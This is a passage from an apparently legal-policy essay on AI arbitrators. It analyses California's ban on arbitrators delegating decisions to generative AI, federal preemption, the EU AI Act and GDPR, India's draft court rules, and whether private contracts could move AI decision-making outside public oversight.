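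The better argument is that the parties can't waive section 1282.1. Neighbouring sections of California's arbitration law, on the number of arbitrators and the conduct of hearings, begin with an exception for parties who agree otherwise. The legislature included no such exception in section 1282.1. The bill's supporters also included SEIU California, a labour union group whose members are among the people most likely to face arbitration clauses they can't negotiate. The rule would do almost nothing for them if a standard-form contract could waive it.

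The act sets no penalty for an arbitrator who breaks the rule. Lawyers who break their part of it risk court sanctions and professional discipline, as the law firm Reed Smith noted of the January draft, which also had no penalty for arbitrators. If an arbitrator breaks the rule, the most likely consequence is that a court will vacate the award. California courts can do this if an arbitrator's conduct "contrary to the provisions of this title" substantially prejudiced a party, and section 1282.1 is part of that title.

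This has the drawback of letting a losing party challenge a procedure it chose. Marlow and Dunning could both agree to let AI decide, and neither would complain while the case was going well. If Dunning then lost, it could ask a court to throw out the award because AI had decided the case. A judge might refuse because Dunning had kept quiet, but that would let the parties' agreement override a mandatory rule. Fining the arbitrator or the provider instead would have avoided this problem.

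### Does it reach the American Arbitration Association's service?

Suppose the office building is in Sacramento, the seat is in California, and both companies opt in to the association's AI Arbitrator in 2027. Puri, a former San Francisco judge, thought the longer draft of the bill would make the service "virtually unusable", and Reed Smith concluded that under that draft California-based cases couldn't use it at all.

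The final wording could still cover the AI Arbitrator, which analyses each issue and proposes a winner. The association's rules call the result a "preliminary decision", which sounds like at least "part" of a decision. Section 1282.1 also lacks the word "solely", which narrows another bill that Newsom signed the same day. That bill, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so a manager may still take a machine's recommendation into account.

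But an arbitrator can ask AI for a draft without delegating the decision. The act also forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, lawyers may still use AI for research, drafting and document review if they remain responsible for the legal judgment. It would be strange to give the same verb a much stricter meaning for arbitrators.

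Evans, writing about the FAA in *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*, suggests factors that a California judge could also use. He asks whether the arbitrator has the evidence, expertise and time to evaluate the AI's analysis, and whether she is free to reject it. Pressure from the institution to follow the AI's recommendation would count against her independence. He thinks the association's model satisfies these factors.

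On that approach, the service is probably lawful in California if the arbitrator does the work the association describes. An arbitrator who approved each draft after a quick look would break the rule, even though both companies had opted in.

The disclosure rule may cause more trouble. If the system's draft relies on a precedent that neither company cited, the arbitrator arguably has to tell both companies and invite comments before using it. The association could comply by showing them the system's analysis, which they don't currently see.

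The act's definition of generative AI also leaves a gap, because it covers only systems that can generate text, images or other content resembling their training data. The models that vote on the winner in Arbitrus only sort cases into categories. A human arbitrator who adopted the models' vote and wrote her own reasons might therefore not have delegated anything to generative AI. An arbitrator who picked the winner herself but had a language model work out the reasons would be at greater risk of violating the act.

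### A contract that names the machine

Section 1282.1 forbids an arbitrator to delegate to AI. Read literally, it stops a human arbitrator from leaving even one issue to AI, but it doesn't apply when the contract appoints an AI system as sole arbitrator, because the system decides the case itself and delegates nothing.

A court could avoid that result by holding that only a human can be an "arbitrator" under California law. The existing act already requires a "person" selected as neutral arbitrator to disclose possible conflicts. Under that reading, the machine's decision would not be an award, and Marlow couldn't ask a California court to confirm it. But Marlow could still sue Dunning for breaking its promise to accept the decision, because section 1282.1 regulates arbitrators and doesn't void such a promise. Dunning would respond that the section reflects a public policy against machine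 decisions. A judge might agree, though the legislature could have forbidden these contracts explicitly if it wanted to.

The act most clearly affects a third kind of contract, which names a retired judge and requires her to sign whatever the machine decides. Under the reasoning of the Quebec ruling against Michel Jeanniot, such an award would probably have been valid because the parties agreed to the arrangement. In California, the judge has delegated her decision, and if the rule against delegation is mandatory, the parties' agreement doesn't make the award valid.

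A marketplace could still let AI decide refunds, because those are internal decisions that no arbitrator makes. Companies that want an AI arbitrator can also seat the arbitration in Nevada. It is unclear from the section whether it would apply to a California business that does this.

### Whether federal law overrides the ban

If a losing party relies on section 1282.1, the winner may argue that the FAA preempts it. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered this in January and thought the FAA wouldn't preempt the bill, because the bill gives guidelines for using AI and doesn't affect "the arbitration of claims".

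That answer is too simple. According to the committee's own summary of the law, the FAA displaces state rules that interfere with the enforcement of arbitration agreements or treat them worse than other contracts. If two companies agree that AI will decide their dispute and California forbids their arbitrator to comply, the state has interfered with the agreement.

Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks preemption unless the Supreme Court holds that automation is itself prohibited. He relied on *Concepcion*, which protects the basic features of arbitration. A company would argue that these include the choice of decision-maker.

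States could forbid machine-only arbitration mainly because, on Horton's reading, the FAA doesn't cover it and so can't preempt a state law against it.

This defence doesn't cover the law California passed. Section 1282.1 regulates human arbitrators who use AI, and on any reading the FAA covers human arbitrators. The ban is therefore most exposed to preemption in the cases its text covers.

California can also answer that states already regulate how arbitrators behave, for example by making them disclose conflicts of interest, and that requiring an arbitrator to decide for herself supports arbitration. This argument is strong if the parties expected her to decide, but weak if they had agreed that she would follow the AI, because the state is then overriding their choice.

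Second, many contracts adopt California's arbitration law. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the FAA doesn't stop courts from applying state procedural rules that the parties have chosen. A contract that adopts that law but also requires an AI decision would give a judge conflicting instructions.

So the ban should survive a legal challenge when an arbitrator secretly leaves her decision to a chatbot, but it is vulnerable when informed companies agreed to let the chatbot decide. Secret use matters more in practice, and it is what LaPaglia alleged against the arbitrator in the Valve case.

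The FAA can also preempt state laws that only require disclosure. Montana once required contracts to announce an arbitration clause in underlined capitals on the first page. In *Doctor's Associates v. Casarotto* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the FAA preempted this rule because it applied only to arbitration clauses. A state law requiring a prominent warning about AI arbitrators could be preempted for the same reason, at least where a human signs the award.

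### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as the people who use them. It classes systems as "high-risk" if they help judges to research facts and law and apply the law to a case. AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration, is also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Systems that only do a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files, can fall outside the category.

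High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that supply them must test and document them, keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. Pabakhsh (2025), in *AI in Arbitration*, adds that the Act also applies to suppliers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Someone affected by a decision based on such a system can ask its user to explain the AI's role.

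The parties to a dispute can't waive these duties, because they bind the supplier and the user regardless. If Serra and Holm chose an AI arbitrator for their coffee dispute, its provider would still need to arrange human oversight.

It is less clear how much oversight the Act requires. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but that final decision-making must remain human. However, a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself create duties. The binding article requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. A provider might claim to comply by having an engineer watch the system without reading any awards. This arrangement would fit poorly with the preamble, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

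These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

### Could a breach block a foreign award?

Pabakhsh imagines a Belgian and a German company that arbitrate in the United States. The arbitration centre uses an AI tool that breaks the Act's rules. The tribunal relies on the tool to draft the award, doesn't disclose how much it relied on it, and gives no proper reasons for several findings. The winner then asks a Belgian court to enforce the award.

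Pabakhsh sees two grounds under the New York Convention for refusing to enforce an award. The procedure may have departed from the parties' agreement or the applicable law (Article V(1)(d)). Enforcement may also violate Belgian public policy, especially since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal.

The first ground depends on the wrong law. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, American law governed the procedure, and the AI Act isn't part of American law. The Belgian court could refuse enforcement if the parties had been promised human decision-makers, but it wouldn't need the Act to do so.

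Public policy is a more promising ground for challenging an award. In *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to treat a basic rule of competition law as public policy when a party challenges an award. A losing party could argue that the AI Act deserves the same status. But that case concerned the legality of the contract that the award upheld, while a breach of the AI Act concerns a tool used to write the award. A fair decision doesn't violate public policy just because the tool's supplier kept an incomplete technical file. If nobody oversaw the system and the tribunal adopted an unexplained result, a judge would have good reason to refuse to enforce the award, though mainly because the hearing was unfair. The Act would be useful evidence of what is acceptable under European law.

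Pabakhsh's example also combines secret use of AI, missing reasons and a lack of real oversight. An award that disclosed the use of AI and gave reasons should be enforceable if its only fault was lacking the right paperwork.

### Individuals in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also gives individuals, but not companies, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right doesn't protect Serra or Holm, but it would protect a shopper, an employee or a sole trader like Nadia if she sold from Dublin.

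A company can rely on one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the individual and the company that controls the data.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The individual has given explicit consent.

The contract exception fits arbitration badly. A human could decide whether a pair of headphones was faulty, so an automated decision is hard to call necessary. The shopper's contract may also be with the shop rather than the arbitration provider.

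Consent must be explicit, specific and freely given, and the person can withdraw it. Clicking to accept general terms that never mention AI wouldn't be enough. Even if the consent is valid or the contract exception applies, the person keeps the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. A provider therefore can't use either exception to make a machine's award final against them without recourse to a human. These protections go well beyond American law.

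An AI's award may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human arbitrator signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was a "decision" because lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI's draft awards could be automated decisions if the arbitrator nearly always follows them.

A 2013 EU directive on consumer dispute resolution also limits when someone can agree to arbitrate. An agreement made before the dispute arose doesn't bind a consumer if it takes away her right to go to court. A dispute body can impose a solution on her only if it told her beforehand that the result would be binding and she specifically accepted this. These rules apply whether a human or a machine decides, and they would keep most of the American clauses that worry Horton from binding consumers.

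The EU revised that directive in 2025. Under the European Commission's proposal for the revision, if a dispute body handled a case by automated means, either party could ask for a natural person to review the outcome. Such a right suits small claims because most people would accept a quick decision about headphones, and the provider would have to pay a human reviewer only when somebody objected.

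### India's draft rules for courts

India's Supreme Court has proposed stricter rules, but for courts. It published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) for comment on 3 June 2026. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment". No court could reach an outcome through an algorithm alone or use AI to predict who will win. The draft calls its prohibitions absolute, so a judge couldn't set them aside even if both sides preferred a decision by AI.

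It otherwise encourages the use of AI. Courts would have to look for useful applications and give written reasons for refusing one. An officer could even skip checking an AI's output if they recorded why, which seems a surprising exception in rules about accountability.

The draft covers the Supreme Court, the High Courts and other courts, including "Tribunals and statutory Commissions". It doesn't mention arbitral tribunals. Its rules are written for bodies with a permanent president and an AI committee, and an arbitrator appointed for one unpaid loan has neither. So although "Tribunals" could be read to include arbitral tribunals, the private platforms that Indian lenders use would remain outside the rules.

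*Beyond the Courtroom* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, September 2026) argues that arbitration shouldn't copy the draft wholesale. A court is a single public institution, while the lawyers, arbitrators and administering body in an arbitration use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. The article does endorse the principle that humans must decide. It also reports that on 2 July India's Supreme Court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI "as if it were a precedent".

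Separate rules for each role make sense, but they don't justify leaving arbitration out. A borrower who loses her savings under an arbitral award is in much the same position as one who loses them under a court judgment, but has fewer ways to correct a mistake.

### What a statute on AI arbitration could require

Evans wants Congress to decide whether to allow machine-only arbitration. If Congress allows it, he proposes that the law cover six matters: consent, explanation, bias, responsibility, court review and the kinds of dispute to exclude.

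He would require the parties to agree specifically to a decision by a computer program, and would not accept a standard-form clause as consent. Congress is the right body to impose this, because a federal statute can't be preempted as Montana's warning was. The 2022 federal law on sexual assault and harassment claims lets the person bringing the claim reject an arbitration clause signed before the dispute and still choose arbitration afterwards. A similar rule could let consumers and workers reject a clause naming an AI arbitrator.

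Evans would also ban "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can trace. Nobody can fully trace how any current language model reaches an answer, so a strict ban would exclude them all. Requiring only a written explanation would be too weak, since Arbitrus could comply with reasons written after the vote. A more useful rule would require the provider to keep the exact version of the system that decided each case, so that an expert could rerun a disputed one.

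He proposes new grounds for court review, covering malfunctions, systematic bias and failures to process the evidence, and would let judges examine how the system works. This would close much of the gap he finds in section 10. But if every loser could demand an investigation of the model, AI arbitration could become slower than human arbitration. Congress could require the loser to show first that the alleged fault probably changed the result, and could limit review in routine cases to a rerun.

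His proposal on responsibility is less developed. He says the law should define the roles and liabilities of developers, institutions and the parties who invoke these systems, but he doesn't say who should pay if a faulty system decides 10,000 cases wrongly. The institution that sells the service is the best candidate, since it chooses the model, collects the fees and can insure against mistakes. Human arbitrators generally can't be sued for their decisions, so Congress would have to say whether that immunity extends to a company selling automated decisions.

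Finally, Evans suggests that only humans should decide some disputes, such as employment discrimination and civil rights claims. A dispute's legal category is only a rough guide to whether a machine should decide it. Both a discrimination case and an ordinary claim for unpaid wages may depend on whether a manager is lying. A right to demand a human decision-maker would let the worker judge whether her own case needs one.

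## Could private contracts take AI decisions out of public control?

Evans's proposals assume that Congress will decide whether to allow machine arbitrators. It may never get the chance if companies can introduce them by contract first. This worry, which can be called the bypass argument, has five steps:

1. Parties can give a machine power over their disputes by contract, without any new statute.
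2. Machine decisions are so cheap that companies will write them into more and more contracts.
3. Courts barely review the results.
4. Private cases leave no public record and set no precedent, so outsiders can't see what is going wrong.
5. By the time lawmakers act, companies and lawyers depend on the system too heavily to give it up.

If all five are true, machines could gain authority over people's rights without voters or legislators agreeing to it. The founders of Arbitrus predict and welcome something very similar.

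### The "Arbitration State"

Gandall and colleagues use the name "Arbitration State" for a future in which most litigation has moved into private, automated arbitration and legislatures matter much less. The idea grew out of an earlier article by one of them, Jack Kieffaber, about an imaginary legal system called Judge.ai. Under Judge.ai, you can ask the machine whether the statutes allow something before you do it, and it will rule the same way if you go ahead. If voters dislike the answer, they ask the legislature to "patch" the statute.

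Gandall and colleagues accept that no country is likely to rebuild its law this way. But they call a contract, which may bind only two parties, "a constitution for a very small country". Two companies can adopt a machine judge immediately and drop it if they don't like it.

They expect automated arbitration to prevail wherever people are free to replace public law with a contract, because it is cheaper and faster. Criminal and constitutional law are harder to replace this way because the government insists on controlling them. They argue, however, that people increasingly speak, shop and work on companies' platforms, where law "will be what the company says it is". They expect the company's AI to make those decisions. As evidence, they cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as speech that states can't freely control.

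That case doesn't support a claim that broad. It limits how states can regulate the moderation of posts, but platforms are still subject to contract and fraud law, and someone who steals from customers on a platform can still go to prison.

The founders say openly that consumers would fare badly under their plan. They say an Amazon customer probably has a better chance of amending the U.S. Constitution than of making Jeff Bezos refund her for missing towels. They write that arbitration is "largely designed so that you lose" and that with Arbitrus "you just lose faster and more transparently". They offer no remedy and say they have never claimed that any of this rests on morals.

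This admission weakens the comparison with a small country, because that comparison depends on both parties having agreed to the constitution and being able to amend it. If only the company can amend it, the arrangement is closer to what they call, in a footnote, "a dictatorship that doesn't require force".

### Is a contract enough?

The marketplace froze Nadia's $5,000 under its own terms, using a fraud system that no legislature had approved. Even if the FAA doesn't cover machines, contract law may hold people to a promise to accept a machine's decision. So companies can start using AI to decide disputes without a new statute.

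But a contract has force only because of public law. Marlow needs a judge and a sheriff to collect from Dunning, and Congress and the courts decided when those officials would help the winner of an arbitration. Resnik (2015) writes in *Diffusing Disputes* that from 1925 until the mid-1980s, duties to arbitrate rested on consent. The Supreme Court then began to enforce clauses that companies impose on customers and job applicants. This was a public decision, even though it was made by judges rather than voters.

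Nobody has publicly decided whether AI should also have the powers that Congress gave arbitrators in the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925. A legislature can close that gap. Gandall and colleagues concede that the state can regulate the boundaries of a contract, and that either strong unconscionability rules or an amendment to the FAA could stop them.

### Will low cost spread the clauses?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their institutions bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. One cause is competition, since companies that keep close human oversight may fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. In arbitration, a provider that pays human arbitrators would struggle to match the price of one that pays mainly for computing.

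The low price has led to few known cases so far, and companies can decide complaints themselves more cheaply than any arbitrator could. *The Corporation as Courthouse* (Van Loo, 2016) reports that few consumer disputes reach arbitration, while institutions such as Apple's customer service department handle hundreds of millions a year. American Express, for example, decides disputes over sales between shoppers and Home Depot. Companies treat these processes as trade secrets, and some have considered a customer's social network in deciding how to handle a complaint.

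So a shopper with broken headphones is far more likely to deal with a company's complaints software than with an AI arbitrator. In disputes like hers, much of the bypassing of public control already happens without arbitration, and a ban on AI arbitrators would not change that.

Public courts can use the same technology. Horton describes an AI trial system in Hangzhou, China, that questioned the parties to a lending dispute in 2019, analysed their evidence and ruled within thirty minutes. Low cost is therefore a reason to automate decisions, but not in itself to make them private. Companies have other reasons to want private decisions, such as avoiding class actions and publicity. A cheap public service for small claims would remove one of the best arguments for private AI arbitration.

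### How much do courts see?

Courts barely review whether an award is right, but they do more to protect consent and procedure. They have rejected a Quebec award whose arbitrator cited invented cases, a lender's one-sided choice of platform, and Live Nation's rules for mass arbitration. But the invented cases were easy to check. A court would have no such clue if an AI arbitrator invented nothing but misread a clause in fluent prose, and one model could repeat that kind of mistake in thousands of cases.

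Resnik considers the current American arbitration system unconstitutional because the Supreme Court sends people to private decision-makers without checking the procedures they'll face. She thinks it could be made lawful if courts examined the fairness of the procedures in advance and supervised them afterwards. People without money would also need fee waivers, group claims or other help, and the public would need access to the proceedings and the results. The Supreme Court has not adopted these conditions, but an AI provider could meet several of them voluntarily.

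### What the public loses when cases go private

The classic attack on private justice is about settlement. Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, wrote *Against Settlement* (1984) when American judges had begun to press parties to settle. He objects to treating a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours that somebody needs to end. He argues that judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the constitution and statutes and make them effective. Courts can't go looking for cases, so each settlement takes away a chance to do this.

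He also argues that settlement favours the rich. A poor claimant may settle because they cannot predict the result, need the money now, or cannot pay for a trial. A judge can partly correct for this by asking questions or calling witnesses. An AI arbitrator could also ask questions if its provider allowed it, so this objection applies less to AI arbitration than the objection about interpreting the law in public.

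Glover (2015), in *Disappearing Claims and the Erosion of Substantive Law*, goes further, arguing that companies can use arbitration contracts to turn legal claims into "mere nullities" and so effectively rewrite the law out of public view. *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) shows how this can happen. Merchants accused American Express of breaking antitrust law. Proving it would have taken an expert report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, while no single merchant could recover more than about $38,500. The Supreme Court still enforced the clause that stopped them from sharing the cost in a group claim, so the merchants could no longer afford to use the antitrust law, even though it hadn't changed.

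AI could help such claimants. If software could do the economic analysis for $5,000, a $38,500 claim might be worth bringing. That would weaken one of Resnik's main complaints, that almost none of the hundreds of millions of people whom companies have bound to arbitrate ever do. But her complaint about closed proceedings would become more important, because more claims would be decided in private.

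There is some evidence that arbitration keeps disputes about AI out of public view. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examined U.S. federal court opinions involving AI and found that arbitration and standing (the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury) often ended claims before a court could consider the alleged harm. Several kinds of harm listed in collections of AI incidents rarely appeared in the opinions. Arbitration isn't the only possible reason, since many people settle early or never complain.

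Fiss's critics reply that courts aren't the only bodies that express public values; legislatures and regulators do too. Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, say he entrusts the task "perhaps disproportionately" to courts. Most contract disputes also hold few wider lessons. Whether Marlow's switchboards were faulty matters to Marlow, Dunning and the people in the building, but a published judgment would do little to develop the law.

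The economic defence of private justice goes back to "Adjudication as a Private Good", a 1979 paper by William Landes and Richard Posner. According to Wagner's *The Dispute Resolution Market*, thinking of adjudication as a private good has become increasingly common since then. But Landes and Posner also warned that private judges have little reason to write precedents, because strangers could use them without paying.

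Language models change that calculation because they can write reasons at almost no cost. Confidentiality is now the main obstacle to publication, and a provider could reduce that obstacle by removing names. Private justice doesn't have to be secret. Arbitrators in the American cotton trade, for example, have long recorded their decisions in written opinions.

### The diamond dealers

A secret arbitration system can still serve its users well. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members had to bring disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators. Members settled most of the disputes, about 150 a year, in compulsory conciliation. The arbitrators decided the rest without giving reasons, and the club kept the result secret if the loser paid promptly.

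If a loser hadn't paid within ten working days, the club posted his photograph on its wall. It also told the other diamond exchanges, of which there were twenty worldwide. A dealer could lose his membership and with it much of his trade, so winners rarely needed a court. Bernstein concludes that a private system like this survives only if its members find it serves them better than the state's law does.

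This looks like a successful bypass, but the dealers had protections that a shopper lacks. They elected their arbitrators from among themselves for two-year terms, and they knew one another's reputations. A dealer could be the buyer in one dispute and the seller in the next, so he had little to gain from rules that favoured either side.

The club also worked within public limits. It could refuse cases that involved "complicated statutory rights", and in one dispute it agreed to decide who owned some goods but left a trademark question to the courts. A New York court sent one trader's case to an independent arbitrator because of the risk of bias, after a circulated letter accused him of sympathy with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

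Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that even in this system, trust among diamond merchants had eroded and they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. The merchants could at least see the decline, but customers scattered across a country, each with one confidential case, might not notice a similar one.

### Would lawmakers act too late?

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to fear that private contracts would take AI decisions out of public control. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need human labour and thought. A legal system that needs lawyers, clerks and arbitrators has to employ people who can object or resign, and that influence disappears if AI replaces them.

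They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. If young lawyers expect machines to decide small contract cases, few will learn how to decide them. A state that banned machine arbitrators fifteen years later might struggle to find enough people to replace them.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that law, the state and politics cannot regulate truly autonomous AI, and that states are helping to create a situation they will be powerless to change.

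That seems too pessimistic for arbitration. California passed its ban on delegating decisions to generative AI less than eleven months after the American Arbitration Association opened its service, when hardly anyone depended on it. The EU had legislated earlier. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) predicts that law will become a key means of keeping humans involved in important decisions when competition creates pressure to replace them. It also suggests that AI could tell people about proposed laws that affect them and help them take part. These are hopes, but the early statutes show that lawmakers can act before a technology is widespread.

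The history of consumer arbitration is less encouraging. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, issued a rule against clauses that keep customers of financial companies out of class actions. Congress cancelled it before companies had to comply. Companies had come to rely on the clauses and lobbied to keep them, though there was no technical obstacle to changing them. If a state acts alone, the Federal Arbitration Act may also preempt its law. The risk of acting too late is therefore greatest for standard-form contracts, where a few large companies gain a lot and each customer loses a little.

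### Two parties, outsiders and the law itself

The bypass argument tends to treat several kinds of authority as one. Marlow and Dunning can give a machine authority over their $40,000. If both understood the clause, the public has as little reason to object as it would if they split the money or flipped a coin for it.

Private contracts can't give an AI arbitrator power over anyone except the parties. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an employee had agreed to arbitrate, but the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could still sue his employer over his dismissal because the agency was not a party to the agreement. Likewise, if a switchboard catches fire, an injured tenant can sue Marlow even if an AI arbitrator has found the switchboards sound. An award may still affect outsiders, for example by leaving Marlow unable to pay its suppliers, but they keep their own legal rights.

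The two companies also cannot change the law, because no court has to follow a machine's award in a later case. But one widely used system could shape how people understand the law in practice. If every construction lawyer knows how a model interprets "completion", they will write contracts with that interpretation in mind, even if judges would interpret the word differently.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce law. He warns that this could make legal doctrine more centralised, more brittle and easier for those agents to shape. He is writing about AI far more capable than people, but a single popular AI arbitrator could have a similar effect much sooner, even without formal power to make law.

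### One model with one mistake

Suppose a region has 20,000 contract disputes a year. One AI model decides 18,000 of them, and courts and human arbitrators decide the other 2,000. The model is wrong in 5% of its cases, while humans would be wrong in 10%.

But the model makes the same error in every case it gets wrong. Construction contracts often require a subcontractor to give notice of a delay within, say, ten days. Under this region's law, late notice reduces a claim only by the harm the lateness caused, but the model rejects the whole claim. Subcontractors therefore lose 900 cases a year that they should have won. At an average of $20,000 a case, general contractors keep $18 million a year that they owe to subcontractors.

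Human arbitrators would have made 1,800 mistakes in the same 18,000 cases, so the model is better by that measure. But the human mistakes would probably have hurt both sides. Human arbitrators would also have disagreed with one another, and a subcontractor who lost might have heard about a competitor who won on the same wording. A single model produces no conflicting awards for the subcontractor to hear about.

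Marlow probably wouldn't notice the error, because it sees only one award, with plausible reasons. A lawyer who represents many subcontractors might spot the pattern, but the practical advice would be to send notices on time. General contractors might discover the error by running test cases, but they would have no reason to mention it. Judges would see only the awards brought to court, and they wouldn't review the model's reading of the law.

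The provider has all 18,000 awards, so it is in the best position to find the problem. But a low success rate for late claims doesn't look like an error to someone who agrees with the model's interpretation of the clause. Checking with another company's model might not help, since different models can make the same mistakes. And if the provider did find the error, announcing it would mean telling thousands of customers that they had wrongly lost money.

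The best warning would come from the 2,000 cases that the model doesn't decide. If a court published a judgment giving the correct rule, a lawyer could compare it with the model's awards. This check would fail if judges relied on the same model.

The provider could quickly correct the error for future cases, but not for past ones. After three years there would be 2,700 wrong awards. Only about 225 would still be within the FAA's three-month limit for asking a court to vacate them, and a mistake of law isn't a ground for vacating even those. The other subcontractors would have to rely on somebody paying them voluntarily.

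Gandall and colleagues say the remedy for a bad decision is "an amendment to the machine" instead of an appeal. They argue that if the machine has in effect tossed a coin over an unclear term, the winner has a reason to help the loser fix it, because the next toss might go the other way. That is sensible for random errors between companies that keep doing business with each other, but it doesn't work here because general contractors always win and so have no reason to help.

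The mistake could even spread to the courts, because judges often use trade customs to interpret contracts. If everyone in the region has treated late notice as fatal for several years, a general contractor could argue that this is now what such clauses mean.

A uniform error is much more dangerous if nobody can see it. A state's highest court can also make one mistake that binds everybody, but it does so in a published judgment that lawyers can criticise, a later court can overrule and the legislature can reverse.

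*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes safeguards that would help. A private company would have an internal appeals unit, separate from the people or systems that made the decision, and an external ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. A public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. In the region with the faulty model, hundreds of appeals about late notices would stand out in the register. An appeals unit that used the same model would repeat the mistake.

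The provider could also send a random 5% of its cases to human arbitrators, who would decide them without seeing the model's answer. That would be 900 cases a year, about 45 of them involving the error. Even if the humans misread a few, about forty disagreements over one clause would be easy to notice. In England, a single test case could also settle how to read the clause, because the Arbitration Act lets a court hear appeals on points of law unless the parties have excluded them.

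### Which public controls survive?

Self-execution removes some public controls but not others. The table compares an award that the winner must ask a court to enforce with a decision by a platform that already holds the money.

| Control | The winner needs a court | The platform holds the money |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A judge can check consent and procedure before anyone seizes money | No check unless the loser sues |
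| Bans on arbitrating certain matters | A court can refuse to enforce the award | A ban on arbitration may not cover an internal decision |
| Licensing | American arbitrators generally need no licence | Businesses that hold or transfer other people's money often need one |
| Disclosure duties | California makes providers publish data on consumer cases | Depends on separate rules for platforms, such as the EU's |
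| Audits | No general American duty, though the EU's AI Act will require testing and records | Depends on whether a regulator has power over the platform |

Confirmation is the biggest loss, since it gave the Calcutta judge the chance to reject L&T Finance's award.

The law still formally limits what people can arbitrate. For example, no contract can let a machine convict someone of a crime or grant a divorce. But a platform rarely needs such powers. It can close a seller's account for suspected fraud without convicting her of anything, and losing the account may cost her more than a fine would.

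Self-execution can make licensing more useful, because a regulator can inspect a company that holds customers' money and, if necessary, shut it down. For instance, California could require a payment company to offer human review as a condition of its licence. A smart contract that nobody controls is harder to regulate.

California's disclosure law already makes arbitration providers publish the name of the company in each consumer case, the result and the amount awarded. This data could show that one company nearly always wins. It wouldn't show the late-notice error, because it leaves out disputes between businesses and the reasons for each award.

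Van Loo thinks courts are at best part of the answer for consumers and that agencies should supervise how companies handle complaints. Such supervision can help catch systematic errors, because an agency can examine thousands of decisions together, while a judge usually sees one. The EU's AI Act is a step in this direction. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) quotes the Act's preamble, which justifies the strict rules for AI in justice by the technology's possible effects on democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial.

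To find the late-notice error, an auditor would need the written awards and also the contracts, the dates of the notices and the version of the model used in each case. Many providers and platforms will delete this additional information unless a law makes them keep it. The auditor would also need human lawyers who could say what the law requires.
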